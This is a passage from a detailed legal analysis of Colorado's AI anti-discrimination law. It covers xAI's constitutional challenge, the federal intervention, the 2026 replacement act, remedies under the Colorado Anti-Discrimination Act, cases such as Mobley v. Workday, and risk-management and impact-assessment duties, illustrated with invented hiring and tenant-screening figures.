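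The 2024 Act didn't spell out what reasonable care required at this stage, but the same three steps suggest an answer. The employer would check the data, find out which inputs caused the gap, and test whether those inputs predicted anything about warehouse work. Suppose the cause was a penalty for gaps in employment, that the penalty predicted nothing, and that dropping it would produce the results in the last row of the table. An employer that kept the penalty anyway would have struggled to show reasonable care. If the gap came instead from a forklift license that the job required, the employer might have needed only to confirm the requirement, record it, and review it the next year.

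An employer could not lawfully have met the duty of care by setting a lower passing score for women, because federal law has prohibited adjusting employment test scores or cut-offs by sex or race since 1991.

### Was it too vague?

The fullest attack on the duty is xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in federal court in Denver on April 9. xAI objected that the 2024 Act left "reasonable care", "reasonably foreseeable" and "historical discrimination" undefined. It asked how far back historical discrimination goes, and whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century. It also asked whether one consumer's complaint is a "credible report" that a developer must pass on to the attorney general, and objected that the attorney general would both write the law's rules and enforce them.

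Some of these complaints are weak. Juries regularly apply "reasonable care", and the presumption listed steps that would normally satisfy it. xAI also claimed not to know how differential treatment differs from differential impact, a standard distinction in employment law. Many agencies both write and enforce rules, and courts can overturn both the rules and the enforcement decisions.

Measuring discrimination is a more serious difficulty. As xAI pointed out, researchers have cataloged dozens of fairness metrics and don't agree on which to use. The Aurora employer could compare the interview rates of all men and women, or only of those with the same qualifications. A tool can pass one test and fail the other. Courts settle such questions in negligence law over thousands of lawsuits, but only the attorney general could sue under this duty. Without detailed rules, companies might have waited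 years to learn what the attorney general and the courts expected. This uncertainty is a good reason for clearer rules, but it probably wouldn't make the duty unconstitutional unless a court decided that the Act restricted speech, since judges demand more precision from laws that do.

The company also gave the example of a judge who has AI list clerkship applicants with their law schools and grades. The Act might have covered the list as "content" used as a basis for a decision, even though the software introduced no bias. The Act excluded systems intended for "a narrow procedural task", and that exclusion would apply to a program built to make such lists. It would apply less clearly to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which was built for general use. Even if the Act had covered Grok in this case, the duty would have required little, because a plain list creates little foreseeable risk.

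### Did it duplicate existing law?

Federal and state laws already prohibit discrimination in hiring, housing and lending, so xAI argued that the duty served no additional purpose. But xAI was inconsistent about what those laws prohibit. In its free-speech argument, it said they prohibit "intentional discrimination", which makes the 2024 Act look like a drastic expansion, but in its interstate commerce argument it said they prohibit "discriminatory outcomes", which makes the Act look redundant.

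The claim that the duty added nothing is similarly in tension with the claim that it would force xAI to redesign Grok. A lawyer could reconcile the two by saying that existing law already covered the state's goal and only the burden was new. But the burden was new because the duty, unlike a ban on discrimination, required the Aurora employer to check, before anyone sued, whether it was discriminating.

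xAI also stressed that the legislature had made no findings that AI systems discriminate, which is true of the enacted text. Its own complaint supplies some evidence. It cites Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, who reported in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) that the model Claude 2 favored women and non-white people in some simulated decisions. xAI offered this to show that companies already test their models voluntarily. It is also an example of what the duty was for, since the definition protected men and white people too.

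### Did it make developers answer for other people's uses?

A developer can't watch what every customer does with its product, and makers of general-purpose models took this objection seriously. xAI argued that it could be liable for discrimination however unforeseeable it was, but the statute limited the duty to known or reasonably foreseeable risks arising from intended and contracted uses.

The company's contracts show how the limit would have worked. Its consumer terms forbid customers to use Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about credit, jobs, housing and similar matters. If a landlord had done so anyway, xAI would probably have owed no duty of care for that use, because it had prohibited it. Its business terms do not expressly prohibit such uses, and xAI said that companies in health care and legal services already used its products to help make decisions. The duty would have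 applied to those uses, but xAI had chosen to enter that market.

Under the phrase "intended *and* contracted", a developer would seem not to be liable for a use it promoted in sales calls but left out of the contract. The documentation requirement was broader than the duty, because developers had to describe how they had reduced risks from any "reasonably foreseeable deployment". A developer that wanted the presumption therefore had to consider some uses for which it would not have been liable.

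### Was it constitutional?

xAI made six claims, under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause. The United States (2026) filed its own complaint on April 24, which the Justice Department described as resting on equal protection. Colorado has not yet had to answer either complaint, so the replies below come from the text of the Act and from earlier cases.

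xAI argued that designing a model is a form of speech, because every choice about training reflects the company's view of what a truthful answer is. It said Colorado would have forced it to change those choices. Researchers have proposed, for example, balancing a training text that contains "he worked as an engineer" with a copy that says "she". xAI also argued that users have a right to receive Grok's unaltered answers, and that the Act forced developers to speak on a contested subject by requiring disclosures.

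The duty can be defended as a rule about conduct, such as rejecting a tenant. A ban on discriminatory hiring also stops an employer from posting a "whites only" sign, but the Supreme Court has explained that this doesn't make it a law about speech. This defense works well for a company that sells tenant scores but less well for the developer of a general chatbot, because retraining the chatbot to be fairer in hiring could change its answers to people who only wanted to discuss politics or history. But there were ways to comply without retraining. xAI said that every technique required changes to a model's data, architecture or fine-tuning, but then mentioned one that changes only the instructions the model receives. xAI could also have barred its business customers from using its model for high-stakes decisions, as it already barred consumers.

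Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025) shows that in March 2026 a federal judge denied xAI's early request to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose their training data. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) listed the case as pending before the Ninth Circuit in July. The case is only a rough guide for Colorado, which is in a different circuit and whose disclosures concerned bias, a more disputed matter than the contents of a dataset.

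**Interstate commerce.** The 2024 Act protected Colorado residents without requiring that the decision take place in Colorado. xAI, which has no offices in the state, gave the example of a Coloradan who visits an out-of-state clinic that uses Grok. The wording seems to cover that case. But in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down state laws just because they have effects in other states, and xAI sells to customers in Colorado. The 2026 Act largely removes the problem by covering people whom a company evaluates for an opportunity in the state.

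Both complaints attack the exclusion for widening a pool on equal protection grounds. xAI argued that the exclusion offered developers a safe harbor if they built systems to favor certain groups. That overstates its reach, because it covered only an offer, license or use whose sole purpose was to widen a pool. An employer that used a chatbot only to find more applicants might have qualified, but a developer selling the same chatbot for general use would not have. Still, the Act explicitly allowed some differential treatment by race if the motive was diversity, and that would have been its hardest part to defend after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions. A court could have struck down the exclusion and kept the duty of care, since Colorado law generally lets the valid parts of a statute survive.

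The federal government also attacked the duty itself. In a passage quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, it argued that the Act pushed deployers into "demographic-conscious use of AI", because companies would find disparities, fear liability and adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared.

The word "unlawful" removes part of this risk, because a disparity that the employer could justify was not algorithmic discrimination, but the rest is real. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. The Court held that an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable before it discards results on racial grounds. If the Aurora employer had cancelled its results as soon as it saw the 0.60, it might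 have broken federal law while trying to obey Colorado's. It would have been much safer to find out why the gap arose first, and then change the tool for everybody in the next round of hiring. The duty of care should have favored this second approach, but nervous companies don't always take it.

### What the court decided

The court has not ruled on any of these arguments and has made only two important decisions. On April 24, Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the United States join the case, as federal law required once the Justice Department had certified that the case was of general public importance. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended the case and barred enforcement in the meantime, because the pause would save everyone the cost of litigating and no party opposed it.

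The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, last updated on November 16, 2026, shows no request for a preliminary injunction. The only entries after April concern a lawyer's withdrawal in October.

The temporary order bars enforcement against anyone, although xAI asked only for an injunction against enforcement "against xAI". Unless the court rules on a preliminary injunction before mid-December or changes the order, the order will cover every violation during the Act's six months in force. The duty of care will then expire before anyone has enforced it or a judge has explained what it required.

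The order directs xAI to amend its complaint if necessary, and it will be necessary because most of the complaint concerns the duty of care, the definition of algorithmic discrimination and that definition's exclusion for diversity, all of which end on January 1, 2027. xAI can more easily redirect its challenges to compelled disclosure and vague wording at the 2026 Act, which still requires developers to supply documents and still depends on a disputed phrase, "materially influence".

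Attorney General Weiser was never enthusiastic about the 2024 Act. In June 2024 he joined Governor Polis and Senator Rodriguez in promising to revise it. xAI quoted his August 2025 remark that the law was "really problematic" and needed fixing.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The lawsuit was also part of a wider federal effort. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a process to discourage, challenge and possibly preempt state AI laws, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* connects the Justice Department's intervention to the AI Litigation Task Force that the order established. The intervention was the administration's first step in court against a state's power to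 regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

An executive order can't repeal a state statute. The administration needs Congress or the courts for that, and Congress had passed none of the proposed national frameworks when xAI sued. The order could still put pressure on states. Weiser expected that the administration might withhold federal money from Colorado because of the 2024 Act, and he said he would sue if it did.

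The pressure probably helped the 2026 Act along, but the idea didn't come from it. On March 17, more than three weeks before xAI sued, the governor's working group had already proposed dropping the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado politicians had been trying to rewrite the law since 2024. Federal interest in the law continued after the repeal. In July, two months after the legislature voted to replace the law, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that still singled it out.

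### Did the duty add anything to a ban on discrimination?

If "unlawful" meant what it appears to mean, every outcome the duty banned was already illegal under other laws. Only the attorney general could enforce the duty, and a rejected job applicant who sued under another law could not have based the claim on the employer's failure to take the care the 2024 Act required.

The duty did give companies a reason to check their tools for discrimination. Each of the 380 women whom the Aurora tool rejected sees only her own rejection. Without knowing that the rates were 40% and 24%, she is unlikely to suspect the software, let alone sue. The employer can work out those rates in a few minutes, but under an ordinary ban on discrimination it has a reason not to, because the result might become evidence against it. Under the duty of care, failing to look at a foreseeable risk was itself a violation,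 and the attorney general could have acted on it without first finding a victim.

The Act only partly removed companies' reason to avoid testing their systems for discrimination. Documents a company gave the attorney general would have stayed out of public records, and handing them over would not have waived legal privilege. But someone suing under another law could still have demanded the same test results. A cautious company would therefore have run its tests through its lawyers, and some of the findings would have stayed with them.

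The duty also applied directly to the companies that make the software. One flawed tool can affect applicants to hundreds of employers, each of which may have too few applicants to notice a pattern. The developer is often the only company that can find the flaw and correct it for everyone.

It is uncertain how much of this would have happened with a single enforcer. An attorney general can't audit every landlord and employer in Colorado, and one who thought the law needed fixing might not have put much effort into enforcing it. But large companies often comply with laws they don't expect to be enforced against them, because their lawyers, insurers and customers insist on it. The duty would probably have led these companies to do some testing that a ban alone does not. A small landlord who subscribed to a screening service would more likely have sent the required notices and earned the presumption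 without ever looking at the scores.

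## What anti-discrimination law still does

Discrimination was illegal before 2024 and still is, which is a common reply to complaints about the lost duty of care. Some Colorado legislators wanted to rely on existing law alone. The Colorado General Assembly's *Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act of 2026*, a bill from the August 2025 special session, would have replaced the 2024 Act with a part titled "Digital-assisted discrimination prohibited". It opened with a declaration that discrimination is unlawful in every setting the state's civil rights statutes cover. The bill failed, but SB 26-189 also leaves discrimination to those statutes and adds a section on who pays when discrimination involves software.

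How much protection those statutes offer depends on who can sue, what they can win, and whether they can prove their case.

### The Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act

The main state statute is the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act (CADA). It covers employment, housing and places of public accommodation, and the Colorado Civil Rights Division enforces it mainly by investigating complaints, according to the division's *Colorado Civil Rights Commission Annual Report 24-25*. "Public accommodation" means roughly any business or institution that serves the public, including shops, clinics and schools.

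The protected traits vary by area. The employment list includes age. The housing list, in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Housing Practices* (2025), omits age but includes having children, military service and source of income. Screening software that marks down tenants over 70 therefore breaks no rule in the housing part, but software that marks down people who pay with housing vouchers may well break one. Landlords with three or fewer units are exempt from most of the source-of-income rules. Any landlord may check an applicant's credit if they check every applicant's.

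Before suing, a rejected job applicant must file a charge with the Civil Rights Division, normally within 300 days, and can ask for permission to sue if the case is still open after 180 days. A rejected tenant can skip the Division and go to court within two years. The state can also start a case itself. The Colorado Civil Rights Commission oversees the process, and a 2020 version of its rules lets the commission, any of its members or the attorney general file a charge over a practice with a "significant societal or community impact", using information from any source.

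| | Employment | Housing | Services open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Charge with the Division | Charge or lawsuit | Charge with the Division |
| Remedies for intentional discrimination | Job, back pay, future pay, capped damages | Actual and punitive damages, court orders | Court order, plus damages or a $5,000 fine |
| Does CADA reach disparate impact? | Yes | Probably | Unsettled |
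| Remedies for disparate impact alone | Job, back pay, future pay | No separate limit | Unsettled |

The remedies for discrimination in services date from 2025. Plural Policy's *HB 25-1239* (2025) describes an act that merged the separate provisions for people with disabilities into CADA's general protections. A successful claimant can choose either the fine or actual losses plus compensation for harms such as distress. Faegre Drinker's *2025 Legislative Developments for Colorado Employers* reports that compensation for such harms is limited to $50,000.

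### How far it reaches disparate impact

The Colorado Revised Statutes' *C.R.S. Section 24-34-405* bars compensatory and punitive damages where an employment practice is unlawful "solely because of its disparate impact". That wording means disparate impact alone can make a practice unlawful. Someone who wins such a case can still get the job, lost pay and possibly lawyers' fees. Back pay can go back at most two years before the charge, and the court subtracts whatever the person earned, or could reasonably have earned, in the meantime.

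Suppose a tool wrongly screens out an applicant for a job paying $42,000 a year. She is out of work for four months and then finds a job paying $36,000. A year after the rejection, she has lost $18,000 in pay. Hiring an expert to analyze the tool's results could easily cost more than that, and she recovers her legal costs only if she wins and the judge agrees to award them. Few lawyers would take such a case for one client.

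A plaintiff who proves intent can recover more. Damages can then reach the federal caps of $50,000 to $300,000, depending on the employer's size, or $10,000 to $25,000 at employers with fewer than 15 workers. An employer can avoid punitive damages by showing good-faith efforts to prevent discrimination, and testing its hiring software would be good evidence of that. This gives employers some reason to test, but only as a defense against claims of intentional discrimination, which are the hardest to bring over software.

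The housing part of CADA prohibits refusals "because of" a trait and doesn't mention disparate impact. The commission's rules describe it as substantially equivalent to the federal Fair Housing Act, which the US Supreme Court held covers disparate impact in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015). A Colorado court would probably interpret the housing part of CADA the same way.

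The statute and the rules are both unclear about services, which matters for lending. The housing part of CADA covers loans to buy, build or repair a home. Someone refused a car loan or a credit card would have to argue that the lender is a public accommodation and that a neutral scoring formula can violate the public accommodations part of the law. The 2024 Act covered all of this lending by name, although its definition of algorithmic discrimination also depended on another law making the result unlawful.

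### Section 1707 and the division of fault

Section 6-1-1707 of the 2026 Act covers state, but not federal, discrimination claims that arise from a decision a covered system materially influenced. A developer or deployer "may be held liable" in such a case, and the court must divide fault between them based on each one's responsibility.

In the Denver landlord example, a court might find that the screening score discriminated, award the tenant $100,000, and assign 60% of the fault to the landlord and 40% to the screening company. If each owes only its own share, the tenant collects $60,000 from the landlord and must get the other $40,000 from the company. If the company has gone bankrupt, she loses that part. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full amount from either one. Section 1707 doesn't create joint and several liability, but it leaves it in place where existing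 law allows it. Colorado's ordinary rule in injury cases is that each defendant pays only its own share.

The division of fault could leave some victims worse off. A landlord who discriminates normally can't reduce the damages they owe by blaming a supplier. But the section requires courts to divide fault "among deployers and developers", a phrase that isn't limited to the companies being sued, so a landlord sued alone may try to assign a share of the fault to a screening company outside the lawsuit. Suing both is safest for a tenant, and the Act preserves the ordinary rules for adding parties to a lawsuit.

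It's also unclear what "relative fault" means in a disparate-impact case, where liability doesn't require intent to discriminate. Courts will probably look at what each company knew and could have fixed. If the developer warned in its documents that the score was unreliable for people with short credit histories and the landlord used it on them anyway, most of the fault should fall on the landlord. Developers therefore have a good reason to disclose the limits they know about, but less reason to look for others.

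A developer is liable only where two conditions hold:

- The deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.
- The system materially influenced the decision that broke the law.

The first condition is broader than the limit on the 2024 duty of care, so a use that a developer promoted in sales calls but left out of the contract now counts. The second condition brings the dispute over "materially influence" into private lawsuits. If the attorney general's final rules let a company rebut influence by showing that a person independently studied the file, a developer can use the same argument against a rejected tenant. That argument helps the landlord little, because CADA applied to landlords long before the 2026 Act and doesn't depend on how much the software influenced the decision.

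Section 1707 also applies to some companies that the rest of the Act exempts. The exemptions for health-care entities under HIPAA and for medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration cover only sections 1701 to 1706.

### Contracts that shift the blame

Software contracts often make one side cover the other's legal costs. Section 1707 voids such a clause where it would protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own acts that violate Colorado's anti-discrimination laws. A tenant-screening company can't make a landlord pay for discrimination the company caused, and a large employer can't make a small software supplier pay for discrimination the employer caused.

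Either company can get around this by buying insurance. A developer that has supplied the required documents can also have a customer cover it for uses the developer never intended or promoted.

Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, urged companies to review their AI contracts immediately. The advice was sensible because the section has no exception for contracts signed before 2027. It is less clear whether the section forbids a clause that only caps what a developer owes its customer. Such a cap could have "the effect of" shifting liability, which the section forbids, but the section does not restrict other commercial terms.

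### New liability or a clarification?

Lawyers describe the section in different ways. Marmor and colleagues called it a new liability framework. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, wrote that it "reallocates liability" under existing law, and the law firm Krieg DeVault similarly described it as a fault-allocation provision added to existing law.

The text gives some support to both views. It states twice that the Act creates no new private right of action, and the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189* (2026) refers to lawsuits "under existing law". But section 1707 refers several times to liability "under this section", which would be an odd phrase if the section created no liability.

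The question matters most for developers in hiring cases. CADA's employment part applies to employers, employment agencies, unions and anyone who helps them discriminate, and a software company isn't obviously on that list. Another bill in the Colorado General Assembly's 2025 special session would have expressly made AI developers subject to CADA in some circumstances. Its four lead sponsors all later signed on to the 2026 Act, which uses the weaker phrase "may be held liable". The question matters less in housing, because that part of CADA already applies to "any person", including agents.

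Section 1707 is better read as mostly clarifying existing law. A developer can no longer argue that state discrimination law never applies to software suppliers, but the person suing must still show that the developer violated CADA or a similar statute. The new parts are the division of fault, the limit on developers' liability and the ban on blame-shifting clauses.

Even a successful hiring claim against a developer might bring little money. When disparate impact is the only violation, the main remedy is back pay, which CADA requires the responsible "employer, employment agency, or labor organization" to pay. A developer could argue that it is none of these. The court could still order the developer to change the software, which might help future applicants more than the money would.

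### The federal retreat

Federal agencies used to bring some of the disparate-impact cases that individuals can't afford. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The order also told the U.S. attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose such liability, which could include CADA.

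**Employment.** In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles federal job discrimination charges, told its staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. Congress wrote disparate impact into the federal employment statute in 1991, and neither the president nor the EEOC can repeal it. Workers can still sue once the agency closes their charge and gives them the required notice, but without help from its investigators.

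**Credit.** In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed amending its lending regulation to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. This change could harm private claims more than any of the others, because the act doesn't mention disparate impact, the Supreme Court has never decided whether the act covers it, and lenders have a defense if they follow the bureau's rules in good faith.

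**Housing.** In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to delete its disparate-impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts. Deleting them would not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and a tenant can sue without going to the department first.

The federal retreat from disparate impact affects Colorado law less than it might seem to. CADA's employment remedies follow federal law as courts interpret it, so a change in an agency's priorities doesn't change them. But the retreat does leave more enforcement to private lawyers and the state's Civil Rights Division. While it was happening, Colorado repealed the 2024 Act's duty of care to prevent unlawful disparate impact, which a state official would have enforced.

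### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading case on a software company's liability for hiring tools began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. Mobley alleged that the software rejected people because of race, age and disability.

Workday's defense was that it wasn't the candidates' employer. The federal court in San Francisco agreed that Workday wasn't an employment agency either, because it didn't recruit candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of its customers, since they had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC had supported that argument in a brief.

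On May 16, 2025, the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people must choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" at that stage. BriefGlance's *AI on Trial* (2026) reported that people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 had until March 7, 2026 to join.

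In January 2026 Workday challenged the legal basis of the age claim, arguing that the federal age discrimination statute protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have agreed, HR Dive noted, though the San Francisco court took the opposite view in 2017. The retirement organization AARP told the court that accepting the argument would affect millions of older job seekers, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. If the argument prevailed nationally, it could hurt older applicants in Colorado too, because CADA's remedies section directs courts to follow federal decisions on age.

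The age allegations were still in the case on June 22, 2026, when Judge Rita Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds but let most of the new claims proceed (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). One is that the software uses signs such as employment gaps as stand-ins for disability. Workday denies the allegations, saying that its tools look only at qualifications, that it tests them rigorously, and that they don't make hiring decisions.

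Part of the June ruling could help people in Colorado directly. Lin held that California's anti-discrimination laws can apply to applicants who live and seek jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. On that reasoning, a woman in Aurora rejected by an Aurora employer could sue a California software company under California law, however courts interpret section 1707. Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling, and a higher court could reverse it.

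By then, three years of litigation had settled who could be sued and under which laws, but no court had decided whether the software discriminates.

### The Intuit and HireVue complaint

In March 2025 the ACLU of Colorado and other groups filed a complaint with the state's Civil Rights Division and the EEOC against Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, and HireVue, which sells video interview software. They filed it on behalf of a woman identified as D.K., an Indigenous and Deaf Intuit employee who had applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, she had to take an automated video interview, and Intuit refused her request for human captioning. Intuit rejected her, and the feedback advised her to practice "active listening".

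A claim like this needs much less group evidence than Mobley's. D.K. knew what the obstacle was and had asked for help with it, so she could complain about her own treatment. She can also cite the commission's rules, which require an employer to choose and run its tests so that they measure an applicant's job skills rather than impaired hearing or speech, unless the job requires those abilities.

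Her complaint also alleged that automated speech recognition works worse for Deaf people and for speakers of some dialects, including Native American English. HireVue replied that Intuit hadn't used an AI assessment in the interview, and Intuit denied wrongdoing. D.K. had no way to check whether AI had assessed her. The 2026 Act should make such disputes rarer from 2027, because employers that use covered software must disclose it.

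The outcome may never become public. The Division has 270 days to investigate a charge, plus up to 180 more with extensions, so if it kept the case, its deadline should have passed by mid-June 2026. Its rules generally forbid it to disclose even that someone has filed a charge unless everyone involved consents or the case reaches a public hearing. It could have dismissed the charge or helped the parties settle without announcing either. This confidentiality protects the people involved, but it also keeps other applicants who faced the same software from learning the result.

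### Why lawsuits come late

Surveys suggest that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, Claims Journal reported, yet there has been little litigation over them. Experts said this is because many applicants don't know that software was involved and because suing over new technology is complicated. The 2026 Act addresses the first problem by requiring a notice, but it does little about the second because the notice describes one person's decision, not how the tool treats men and women, or Black and white applicants, as groups.

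A disparate-impact claim depends on those group results. Courts can order an employer to hand them over, but usually only after the lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss. To get that far, a rejected applicant needs facts that make discrimination plausible, and applicants rarely have them.

An applicant could obtain the tool's results without paying for a lawsuit by filing a charge with the Civil Rights Division. Once she files, the employer must keep the applications and assessments of everyone who sought the same position. The Division can ask the employer for documents while it investigates, and if the employer refuses, the Division may presume that the documents would have hurt the employer's case. Both sides can examine the evidence in the file. But the applicant must have some reason to file, and the Division must choose to request data on all the applicants rather than just ask why the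 employer rejected her.

Public statistics are less useful. Representative Jennifer Bacon, a lead sponsor of the 2026 Act, also backed HB 26-1207, which, according to Capitol Releases, would require employers to report the race, sex and job categories of their employees to the state. Those figures would leave out the applicants a company rejected, so nobody could use them to calculate a selection rate.

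A job applicant must also file a charge within 300 days of learning of the rejection, even if nobody suspects the software until much later. The employer can keep using the tool in the meantime. Workday's case covers applications going back to September 2020, and an applicant rejected that month was still waiting in mid-2026 for a court to decide whether the software had discriminated. The duty of care, by contrast, applied before a tool had rejected anyone.

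## Risk management programs and impact assessments

The 2024 Act also required deployers to check for discrimination by running a standing risk management program, writing an impact assessment of each high-risk system, and reviewing every system once a year. Most deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from these duties. All three duties end on January 1, 2027, and the 2026 Act has no equivalent.

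### The program

As enacted in 2024, the act required the program to set out the "principles, processes, and personnel" that a deployer used to identify, document and reduce foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The word "personnel" meant that somebody had to be responsible, though naming a job title would probably have been enough. The deployer also had to keep reviewing and updating the program for as long as it used the system, so a one-time policy would not have complied.

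The program had to be reasonable in light of four things:

- the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent framework
- the deployer's size and complexity
- the nature, scope and intended uses of its systems
- the sensitivity and volume of the data involved.

A single risk management program could cover all of a deployer's systems. A landlord with 90 employees and one screening tool might have needed only a few pages to describe its program. The landlord would put the leasing director in charge of the tool, use the score only for choosing tenants, have someone compare approval rates every quarter, and let the director suspend the tool if something looked wrong. A lender with 30 models would have needed much more, including a list of the models, testers who hadn't built them, and a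 committee with the power to reject a model.

The Act required a deployer's program to be reasonable "considering" the two named standards, so the deployer didn't have to follow either one exactly. The defense for companies that cured their own violations was stricter because it required actual compliance.

### What the two standards ask for

NIST, a federal agency, published its framework in January 2023. It is free and voluntary, and it groups the work under four headings:

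- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks, write policies, and keep a list of the systems in use.
- **Map:** describe what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test the system for accuracy, fairness and other qualities, and record the results.
- **Manage:** deal with the worst risks first, and plan for failures, including how to switch the system off.

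NIST doesn't certify companies, and the framework leaves each organization to decide how much risk it will accept.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is more formal. To follow it, a company adopts an AI policy backed by senior management, then assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It goes through an annex of 38 controls and justifies any it leaves out. It also audits itself at planned intervals and corrects any problems it finds. An outside certifier can check compliance and issue a certificate, normally for three years with yearly follow-up audits. The certificate covers how the company manages AI and doesn't mean that any particular model is fair.

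Neither standard limits how far approval rates may differ between groups. A company could follow either one, record a large gap and choose not to reduce it. The duty of care in the 2024 Act was meant to address such cases.

Because the Act referred to the "latest version" of the NIST framework, federal revisions could also change Colorado's benchmark. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. If NIST had also cut back the material on bias, the benchmark would have weakened without a vote by Colorado's legislature, although the state's attorney general could have designated another framework.

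### An assessment of a tenant-screening score

An impact assessment covered one system or a set of similar systems. The Act listed seven things it had to contain, to the extent that the deployer reasonably knew them or could get them. The table shows what a Denver landlord with 4,000 apartments and 90 employees might have written. The landlord, software and figures are invented.

| Required content | Possible entry |
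|---|---|
| Purpose, intended uses, context and benefits | The score, from 0 to 100, predicts whether an applicant will pay rent on time. Staff refuse applicants below 60. Decisions take one day instead of four. |
| Foreseeable discrimination risks, and steps to reduce them | Applicants with housing vouchers pass much less often. The developer is changing the income calculation. |
| Categories of inputs and outputs | Inputs: credit history, eviction filings, income and rent. Output: a score with up to three reason codes. |
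| Data used to customize the system | Two years of the landlord's own payment records, used to set the cut-off |
| Performance metrics and known limitations | 5% of tenants who scored above 70 fell behind on rent within a year, against 9% of those who scored 60 to 70. The score is less reliable for people with short credit histories. |
| Transparency measures | A notice on the application page and another in the refusal letter |
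| Monitoring and safeguards after launch | The leasing director compares pass rates every quarter. A manager hears appeals. |

The assessment could have made a difference in the second row's case. Suppose 840 of 1,200 applicants without vouchers passed (70%), but 120 of 300 with vouchers did (40%). Colorado's housing law protects voucher holders, and their pass rate is 0.57 times that of other applicants. The landlord investigates and finds that the software compares each applicant's income with the full rent, even though the voucher pays most of it. After the developer changes the software to use the tenant's share of the rent, 186 voucher holders pass (62%) and the ratio rises to 0.89. Tenants in Massachusetts accused the screening company SafeRent Solutions of a similar flaw, and the company settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault.

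Race would have been harder to check, because landlords seldom record it and the Act required only information that a deployer reasonably knew or could get. The landlord could have estimated race from names and neighborhoods, as some lenders do, but the Act didn't specify whether deployers had to do this.

The Act required "an analysis" of foreseeable risks and "any metrics" the deployer used, but no statistical test. A deployer that had measured nothing could apparently have submitted a few paragraphs of general reasoning. The attorney general could have set firmer requirements by rule but never did. A thin assessment might still have earned the presumption of reasonable care, though a company that had never compared its pass rates would have had trouble defending that presumption once someone else compared them.

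### Deadlines and the yearly review

The 2024 act required a deployer to complete an impact assessment when it deployed a system, at least once a year after that, and within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification". Most routine updates would not have triggered the 90-day requirement, because they create no new risk of discrimination. After a substantial modification, the assessment also had to state how closely the deployer had followed the developer's intended uses.

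The 90-day period for completing an impact assessment began when the modified system became available, but the 2024 Act didn't expressly require developers to tell customers about modifications. A landlord using the system could therefore have missed the deadline without knowing the period had begun. The 2026 Act requires developers to notify customers of modifications, but it removes the impact assessment that those notices would have helped with.

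A bill that failed in 2025 would have broadened impact assessments. According to the nonpartisan Colorado Legislative Council Staff's fiscal note, *SB 25-318* (2025), it would have dropped the 90-day reassessment but also required deployers to consider whether a system limited access for people who are pregnant, breastfeeding or disabled, and whether it risked violating laws on trade practices, labor or privacy. Senator Rodriguez sponsored both that bill and SB 26-189, which abolished the assessments.

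The yearly review was a separate duty. An assessment mostly concerned risks, while in the review the deployer had to ensure that a system "is not causing" discrimination, which is hard to do without looking at results. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, but the deployer had to review each system. The first review was due by June 30, 2026, and the Act will be replaced before a second is due. Deployers had to keep their assessments until three years after they stopped using a system, but the Act didn't expressly require a written record of the review.

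### Do such duties work?

Colorado can't provide a direct test of the risk management and impact assessment duties, because they were in force for only six months and nobody could enforce them. Most evidence from elsewhere is about whether companies do the paperwork.

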